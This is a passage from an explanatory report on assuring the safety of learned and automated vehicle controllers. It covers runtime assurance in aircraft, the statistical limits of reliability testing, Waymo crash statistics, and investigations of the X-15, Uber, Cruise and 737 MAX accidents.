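In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and an instructor flying nearby called three times for the student to recover. A fallback that relied on the pilot would have failed, but the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over during the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

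Hobbs and colleagues use Auto GCAS as their main example of runtime assurance, with a human as the primary controller. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover at that moment. If that path would come within a safety margin of the terrain on a digital map, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is clear. The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew.

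The designers ranked preventing collisions only third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must stay off during landing and refuelling, and whenever a part it relies on has failed. With a faulty navigation system, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

To decide when an intervention was needless, researchers in a 1995 study asked pilots to dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the system should act less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground. In a dive as steep as the student's, that corresponds to a height of very roughly 1,350 feet. One pilot warned that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Pilots can choose a setting with smaller margins for low flying.

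Auto GCAS has a very good record. Flying into the ground causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure, and four saves by 2016. A sponsored article in Defense One, *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), put the total at ten pilots in nine aircraft. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers. Israel will soon install it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

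This success is limited evidence that a similar backup could make a neural network safe. If the 1,670 test pull-ups were independent, they show with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than about 1 in 560 attempts. That is excellent assurance for extra protection in an aircraft whose trained pilot rarely flies at the ground, but far too little for a network that needed the backup every few hours. The terrain also stays where the map shows it, unlike the traffic around a car.

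### Flight tests on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test autonomous flight. In 2026 it used infrared sensor data to steer itself into intercept positions against a T-38 jet, as Ryan (2026) reported in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a safety filter on the same aircraft in September 2024. They believe it was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The filter avoids the optimisation by mixing two commands:

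u = (1 − λ) × u_pilot + λ × u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

The backup is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The filter simulates this turn from the current state, and h measures how close the aircraft would come to a limit during it. When the aircraft is far from every limit, λ is near zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe region, h is zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The number β determines how early the filter begins to intervene.

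Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft always stayed within the altitude and position limits. It exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the filter limited only the commanded g-force and the real actuators behaved in more complex ways than its model assumed. The model also ignored wind. The filter's guarantee, like a stability proof, applies to the equations and needs a margin to cover the real aircraft.

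The tests also showed a trade-off between smooth flight and the pilot's control. When the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as λ rose and fell. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup more control near the limit, but they chose to leave the pilot more control. The filter also began to intervene rather far from the altitude floor.

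The paper presents the filter as suitable for AI pilots, but only a human flew in these tests. The tests are still relevant because the filter treats every command alike and the pilot was trying to defeat it. However, a network might push against the limits in ways no test pilot tried, such as by reversing its commands many times a second. Flights that combine the filter with a learned controller would provide stronger evidence.

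### A standard for drones

ASTM F3269, first published by the standards body ASTM International in 2017, was the first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. It is based on the Simplex architecture and focuses most of the verification on the monitor, the switching logic and the backups, so that an aircraft can use a controller that engineers can't verify to existing standards. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the second edition, from 2021, allows for other designs, such as filters. An applicant would still have to persuade the authority that following the standard satisfies the relevant rule.

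The standard allows several backups side by side, for example one to avoid the ground, one to avoid other aircraft and one to stay out of forbidden airspace. Engineers can verify each separately, but two may need to act at once. The system could deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. A drone about to hit the ground might then climb across the boundary of its permitted area before turning back. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both problems, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Whether the simpler design is acceptable depends on what lies across the boundary, such as an empty field or the approach to an airport.

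## How much testing would show that the risk is low enough?

The limit of about 1 in 560 on Auto GCAS's failure rate comes from a short calculation that works for any run of independent successes.

### The 3/n rule

If a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

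(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line holds because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Any higher failure rate would make the clean record even less likely, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. The same rule works for hours of operation if failures occur at a constant average rate.

| Requirement | Failure-free testing needed | How long that takes |
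|---|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 hours (minor) | 3,000 hours | 125 days for one machine running day and night |
| 0.0002 per operation (the No Entry sign alert) | 15,000 operations | 7,500 flights with two signs each |
| One failure in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3,400 years for one machine |
| One failure in a billion hours (catastrophic) | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years for one machine |

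A manufacturer could complete the first test with ten aircraft flying 300 hours each. The last test would take 1,000 years, even with 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. Tests alone can therefore support a claim about a minor failure condition, but not about a catastrophic one.

Even the first test is harder to pass than it looks. A system that fails on average once every 1,000 hours has only a 5% chance of running for 3,000 hours without a failure. A system ten times better still has only a 74% chance. If one failure occurs, the testers need about 4,700 hours in total instead of 3,000. They also can't keep making small changes and restarting until a test succeeds, because about one in 20 versions that only just miss the requirement would pass by luck. An authority therefore needs to know about the unsuccessful tests too.

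### The ultra-reliability arguments

In 1993 two papers argued that testing could not establish the reliability that the most critical software needs. One of the two, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. If the computer processes ten inputs a second, or 360,000 per flight, and any wrong output counts as a failure, it may get at most about three in 10¹⁵ wrong. A perfect score on a million independent test inputs would show only that the error rate is below three in a million, and that limit is a billion times too high.

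Testing could still take too long even if programmers fixed each bug as it appeared and extrapolated the improvement. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which removing six bugs reduced one program's failure probability from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

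Redundancy seems more promising. In the earlier runtime-assurance example, the backup takes over from the network once in 10,000 hours and fails once in 100,000 takeovers, so the system fails once in a billion hours. Testers could check the first figure in 30,000 hours and the second with 300,000 simulated takeovers. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the simulated takeovers start from the states that the network's real failures lead to. Collecting 300,000 real takeovers, at one every 10,000 hours, would again take 3 billion hours.

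Butler and Finelli argue that testing is also unlikely to show whether separately written programs that vote on each answer fail independently. If each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together about once in 3 billion hours. If they don't fail independently, the true figure might be once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure in either case. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently.

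Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a tester should believe about the next failure. If the tester starts with no relevant knowledge and sees no failure in t₀ hours, the chance of a further t hours without one is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Showing that it has an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing would therefore take a billion hours of failure-free testing.

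Littlewood and Strigini note that even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems, so the requirement is not excessive. They criticise aviation's practice of accepting software on evidence of good development, because that evidence doesn't show that the software meets the required failure rate. But a system may be that reliable even if nobody can demonstrate it beforehand. They mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

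Their most useful suggestion for a learned component is probably to design the larger system so that no complex software has to be that reliable. Runtime assurance does this with trusted monitors and backups, although engineers then have to use analysis to show reliability that they can't demonstrate through testing.

### What driverless fleets have shown

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to cars in 2016, using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the 3/n rule requires a fleet to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, so the fleet would need to drive between 214 and 273 million miles.

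Waymo reports that its driverless taxis have now covered a similar distance, 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in five US metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Its comparison with human drivers leaves out motorways and counts crashes regardless of fault. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, using about 50 million of those miles. They read the crash reports and included only the crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police.

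| Source | Human drivers used for comparison | Outcome | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Same urban areas and years | Crashes worth reporting to the police | 68% (60 to 75) |
| Teoh and colleagues | Same | Crashes with a nonfatal injury | 81% (68 to 89) |
| Waymo | Same counties, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives | Crashes with any injury | 82% (79 to 85) |
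| Waymo | Same | Crashes in which any airbag deployed | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Waymo | Same | Crashes with a serious injury or a death | 95% (85 to 99) |

The intervals in the last three rows are calculated from Waymo's crash counts, with the human rate taken as exact. The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo counts a crash in that category only if a police report confirms its severity. Some reports were not available, so three may be an undercount.

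Earlier studies found a difference in the same direction. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites work by Kusano and colleagues that found 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap.

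A confidence interval reflects only chance variation in the number of crashes, and the choice of comparison group can matter just as much. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive, whereas Teoh and colleagues count reported crashes across the whole urban area. The injury crash rate for Waymo's cars is 90% lower than humans' in the first comparison and 76% lower in the second.

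Empty cars also lower the injury figures. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy in them too, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much.

Fatal crashes are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are in fewer of them than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found none in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers would have been in only about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet with the human rate would therefore have had a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in two, the 95% upper limit would be 6.3, so the data still couldn't rule out the human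 rate. Waymo does not report deaths separately, and says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for Cruise, a rival service that stopped driverless operation in 2023, because it did not publish comparable mileage. They also point out that doing better than the average human driver doesn't make a car safe, because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. All of this evidence comes from cars already in service, but an authority that certifies a design has to decide before the cars enter service.

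### Making a test count for more

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations needed to estimate a rare probability. Engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality, then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If p(w) is the real probability of a disturbance sequence w and q(w) is its probability in the simulation, each failure counts as p(w)/q(w). Stress testing also favours dangerous conditions, but mainly to find failures rather than to estimate their rate.

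On the sloping road, the car leaves the lane on the right within 19 steps only if all 19 gusts push right. If left and right are equally likely, this happens once in 524,288 sequences. An engineer could instead simulate gusts that push right 90% of the time:

- About 135 of 1,000 simulated sequences then end in a failure.
- Each failure gets a weight of (0.5/0.9)¹⁹, or 0.000014.
- The weighted average is 0.0000019, which is the correct probability, with a standard error of about 8%.

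Ordinary simulation would need some 82 million sequences for the same precision.

Like adaptive stress testing, the method depends on an accurate p(w) and simulator. It also requires q to cover every way the system can fail. In reality, the car is as likely to leave the lane on the left as on the right, but it almost never leaves on the left in this simulation. The engineer would therefore report half of the true risk with an estimated error of only 8%, and the results would not reveal the mistake.

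A Bayesian argument combines test results with earlier evidence. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, prior knowledge counts as b hours of failure-free operation. After t₀ further hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running for another b + t₀ hours without one. A developer who tests for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants an even chance of a million more failure-free hours therefore needs prior knowledge equivalent to 999,000 hours, so nearly all of the confidence comes from that prior knowledge.

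That knowledge might come from earlier projects that used the same development method. If all n such projects succeeded, and the developer knew nothing else, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, far from the certainty a catastrophic failure condition requires. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

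Conformal prediction makes fewer assumptions and needs no equations for the car or the network. An engineer runs the closed loop n times and records the car's largest deviation in each run. If the next run comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 runs, so the chance that it exceeds all the earlier ones is at most 1/(n + 1). If the largest deviation in 999 runs is 60 centimetres, the engineer can predict that the next run will stay within 60 centimetres. Predictions made this way are right at least 99.9% of the time, averaged over the sets of runs the engineer might have collected. But to guarantee that the chance of a larger deviation is at most one in a billion, the engineer would need about a billion runs, so the method doesn't avoid the problem identified in 1993.

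The 3/n rule also assumes that engineers settled on the controller before the test. If they tune it on the same runs, a clean record may only mean that it suits those runs. PAC-Bayesian bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") allow for this with a penalty. Before seeing any data, the engineers choose a probability distribution π over possible controllers, and the data then lead them to a new distribution ρ. If controllers drawn from ρ never fail in n sampled runs, a standard bound says with confidence 1 − δ that their average failure rate is at most:

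(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n / δ)) / n

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far ρ has moved from π. With 10,000 clean runs, a divergence of 5 and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.0013. The 3/n rule would give a limit of 0.0003, but it requires 10,000 fresh runs.

Herceg (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control*, derives a related bound for linear systems with normally distributed disturbances. Herceg also transfers the guarantee from a distribution of controllers to a single controller, which is what a manufacturer has to install. The bound limits the average of a penalty that grows with the square of the deviation and of the control effort, so an authority would also want a separate limit on how often the car leaves the road.

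These methods all assume that conditions in service resemble the conditions sampled in testing. In the earlier fog example, 15,000 approaches without a failure in clear air would not reveal the problem, and neither would more tests in the same conditions.

### After a software update

After an update, the system in service is no longer quite the one that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a bug fix can add a new fault, with no upper limit on how much worse the new fault could be. They think the only way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the new version for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure.

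Waymo mostly pools the miles from all its software releases, since dividing them would leave too few for each. Its fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 17 million a month. If a release stayed in service for one month and had no serious crashes, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.18 serious crashes per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.21, so a month would barely be enough to show that the release has fewer serious crashes than human drivers. For injuries of any severity, which are much more common, a month is more than enough.

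How much evidence carries over to a new version depends on what changed. A component that only warns the crew does not affect the pictures it receives, so engineers can run its new version on all 15,000 recorded approaches. If the new version also gets every one right, nearly all of the evidence carries over, provided the developers did not use those recordings to build it. Recordings are much less useful for a network that steers, because each recording stops being valid as soon as the new version gives a different command.

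Engineers can also concentrate on the runs in which the two versions act differently. In all other runs, the new version is exactly as safe as the old one, so:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d × c

Here d is the share of runs in which the two versions act differently, and c is the new version's failure rate in those runs. If d is 1%, then 150 such runs without a failure show that c is below 0.02, so the update adds at most 0.0002 to the overall failure rate. Showing the same limit from scratch would take 15,000 runs. The method suits a corrected line of code or a changed threshold. Retraining a steering network usually alters every command slightly, so d is close to 100% and the method saves almost no runs.

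### In a new city

Moving to a new city changes the conditions instead of the software. Waymo's record so far suggests that much of its safety performance carries over between cities. Its rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five areas, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. If five successes in five cities were the only evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would put the chance of success in a sixth city at 6 in 7.

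In a single city, evidence builds up faster for some outcomes than for others. After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo could show a statistically significant reduction in injury crashes. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have had about a 30% chance of having none. Waymo's 271 million miles across all five of its areas also provide almost no evidence about how its cars would handle snow, because none of those areas gets much snow.

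## What have accident investigations shown?

Fleet mileage can show how often driverless cars crash, but investigators can work out how a particular crash happened, often to a fraction of a second. In the cases that investigators have described most fully, a learned or self-adjusting component usually did make a mistake, but whether the mistake hurt anyone depended on how the rest of the control loop responded.

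### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space. On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams flew one to 266,000 feet, about 81 kilometres. During the climb, an electrical disturbance distracted Adams and slightly degraded the controls, according to NASA. On the way down the aircraft went into a spin, came out of it upside down in a steep dive, and broke up at about 65,000 feet, killing Adams. NASA's *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* describes this as the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

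That system, the MH-96, changed its own gains in flight. It contained no machine learning, but it kept adapting in service, which is what worries regulators about "learning AI". The designers made it adaptive because a fixed gain that suited thin air would have been far too strong lower down. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* reports that the aircraft met air pressures from almost nothing to about 1,889 pounds per square foot.

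Air at 65,000 feet is about five times as dense as at 100,000, so at the same speed the control surfaces are about five times as effective. A gain margin of two tolerates only a doubling, so the controller had to lower its gain as the aircraft descended. Seven seconds after the aircraft came out of the spin, the controller entered a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself. According to White Eagle Aerospace's *Dark November Day*, the controller then failed to change its gains as the pressure rose. The oscillation used up the available control movement and in effect overrode the pilot.

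A caption on Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that blames "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". "Non-robust" means that the controller's stability depended too closely on the designers' model. But the limit cycle is a better explanation for the aircraft's failure to recover than for the spin, which came first. People were also part of the control loop. In NASA's timeline, the flight controller told the pilot, Adams, that he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before Adams reported the spin.

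The changes after Adams's X-15 accident mostly concerned the people flying and monitoring the aircraft. The accident board recommended a heading display for the control room and screening pilots for vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Adams's aircraft was the only X-15 with the adaptive controller, and the programme made eight more successful flights without the controller.

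### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

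The sensors worked. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres from her. Within the software's own limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, the car needed about 41 metres to stop. But the software kept changing its label for her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
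| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed the pedestrian's label, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not detect that she was crossing the road, so it usually treated her as stationary until it had tracked her briefly under the new label. If that label was vehicle or bicycle, it then assumed she would travel along her lane. Uber's designers had also not enabled the software to assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk meant to cross.

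The classifier's mistakes mattered, because the software might have predicted the crossing from her speed if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian. But her positions were in the data all along, and a predictor that kept them could have used them whatever the label was.

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for a second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that could prevent a collision, not if it could only make one less severe.

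Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little, because the software also limited how fast the car's deceleration could increase, to 5 metres per second squared per second. If the car had started braking at once, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph instead of 39, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds that ignores any lag in the brakes. If the car had also had the limit of 20 that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

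The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have avoided the collision or reduced the impact speed, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

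The operator was the remaining safeguard, but her phone was streaming a television show and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that her inattention was the probable cause and that Uber's inadequate safety culture led to several contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one the previous autumn, and it rarely checked the videos of where operators were looking. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met jaywalkers, so attentive operators had probably been making up for the software's weakness on earlier drives.

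Uber stopped its road tests and resumed them nine months later at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for jaywalking and no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber also left the Volvo system on and restored the second operator. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software correctly identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because both perception and path prediction had changed, the simulation doesn't show which improvement would have saved her.

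### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Cruise (2024) published its lawyers' report on the accident, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

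A few seconds earlier, when the pedestrian first crossed the Cruise car's lane, a learned component correctly predicted that she would be clear before the car arrived. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in its lane. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down. An accuracy score would count the prediction as a success, but it would not measure whether accelerating on the basis of that prediction was acceptable.

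The software then predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision. It compared each path with the Cruise car's but did not check whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might hit each other. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either. But Exponent also calculated that the car would have missed her if it had begun to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, and the Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Exponent's conclusion about the car is therefore hard to accept, though its conclusion about human drivers may still be right.

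The dragging came from a manoeuvre meant to make the car safer. After some collisions, Cruise's software moved the car out of traffic to reach a minimal risk condition, but after a frontal collision with a person the car was supposed to stay where it was. Just before impact, the laser scanners could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software located her at the side of the car. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the software did not recognise this because of an error in its map.

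Exponent found that only one of two perception errors contributed to the movement after the crash. The software misjudged the woman's position, and better position estimates might have prevented the dragging. The software also intermittently failed to classify her as a pedestrian, but a better classifier would have made no difference to the dragging, because the part of the software controlling that movement treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

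Koopman argues that after probably hitting a person, the car should have waited for a remote operator's approval before moving. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. A much simpler check of wheel speeds ended the manoeuvre. The woman's body was holding back one wheel, and the resulting mismatch put the car into a degraded state in which it had to stop. Without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

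Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. The lawyers found that Cruise staff had meant to let a video show the dragging without mentioning it themselves, and that poor internet connections had probably disrupted the video in several meetings. A regulator that relies on a manufacturer's evidence can miss facts like this, however good its technical rules are.

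Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that a car running the updated version would have remained stationary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased business. NHTSA (2025) counted 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, in all of which the car had taken evasive action.

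### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove past them. No collision resulted, but Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to two pieces of software that had not caused it separately. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the older feature moved the car on.

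The filing gives no accuracy figures for either prediction method. The new method may have been better on average, since manufacturers don't usually replace a method with a worse one. Its outputs were wrong or misleading around school buses, so it was part of the cause. But the software also prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped, and Waymo's fix reversed that order. Waymo installed the fix in every affected car by 17 November, within two months of the first known incident.

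Education Week (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 23 incidents, some of them after the recall. At least one had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

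Better perception might have prevented this, because the software would presumably not have sent a query if it had interpreted the signals with certainty. But the car was in a safe state when it sent the query, and one person's wrong answer was enough to let it leave that state. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026 with a query covering 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the software fix (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). The query will assess whether the fix was adequate, and opening it does not mean NHTSA has found the fix inadequate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

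Another recall in 2026 points more directly to a perception problem. Waymo's cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, the planned remedy is software that avoids entering these zones and detects when a car is in one, which suggests that the existing software didn't detect them reliably. In the meantime, Waymo restricted freeway driving, which controls the risk by narrowing the operational design domain without improving the component.

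### Perception errors and integration errors

Scoring individual components could have exposed some of these faults. Uber's classifier would have scored worse on a test set with many people pushing bicycles across dark roads, and counting missed construction zones might have revealed Waymo's freeway problem. A test of Cruise's position estimates would have needed examples of people lying right in front of the bumper, where the car's laser scanners could barely detect them.

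Testing perception alone would not have shown that Uber's software discarded an object's history, or that Cruise's car drove off after what it classified as a side impact. Engineers could have found both problems by feeding errors into a closed-loop test, as in the taxiing example. For Uber's software, they could have changed a simulated pedestrian's label several times.

Accident reports can't show how common each kind of fault is. Investigators rarely look at drives where a good classifier prevented a crash, or where the rest of the car made up for a bad one. A system with several layers of protection also crashes only when several things go wrong, so investigators will nearly always find an integration failure. Accuracy still matters. In Tempe, one steady and correct label might have prevented the crash.

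Even when incidents are counted, the figure needed to calculate a meaningful rate is often missing. Waymo's 12 citations fell within about seven weeks. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, or roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. To judge the software, an authority would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered and how many incidents went unrecorded.

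### The 737 MAX, a comparison without machine learning

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the airflow. MCAS used only one such sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave a wrong reading. The software therefore pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

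MCAS contained no machine learning, and it did what its requirements specified. The mistake was in the system assessment, where Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. Indonesian investigators found that the reliance on a single sensor and the wrong assumptions about pilots both contributed to the first crash. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, activate only once per event, and leave pilots enough control to override it.

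In the Tempe crash, as with the 737 MAX, a human was the safeguard against a known weakness, and there was too little evidence that the human would respond in time. But the 737 MAX had been through full certification, including the classification of failure conditions, while Uber's car had been through nothing comparable. Arizona did not require an application before road tests. These accidents therefore can't show whether an aviation-style review would have prevented the road crashes. Reviewers would probably have asked Uber what would happen if the operator looked away, but Boeing and the FAA had considered how pilots would respond and still accepted an assumption that turned out to be wrong.

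## Do regulators of cars, medical devices and nuclear plants judge in the same way?

Uber's test car drove on public roads in Arizona without any outside body approving its software first. An American company can't sell a pump that doses insulin automatically until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised it, and a nuclear operator needs a licence for the whole plant before it starts the reactor. Regulators in these sectors also differ in what they want to know about a learned component and in how much they rely on other safeguards to catch its mistakes.

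### The UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which do all of the driving under stated conditions. The rules come in two versions that share a technical core. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

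Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). But the United Nations (2026) formally notified governments on 30 July, giving them six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

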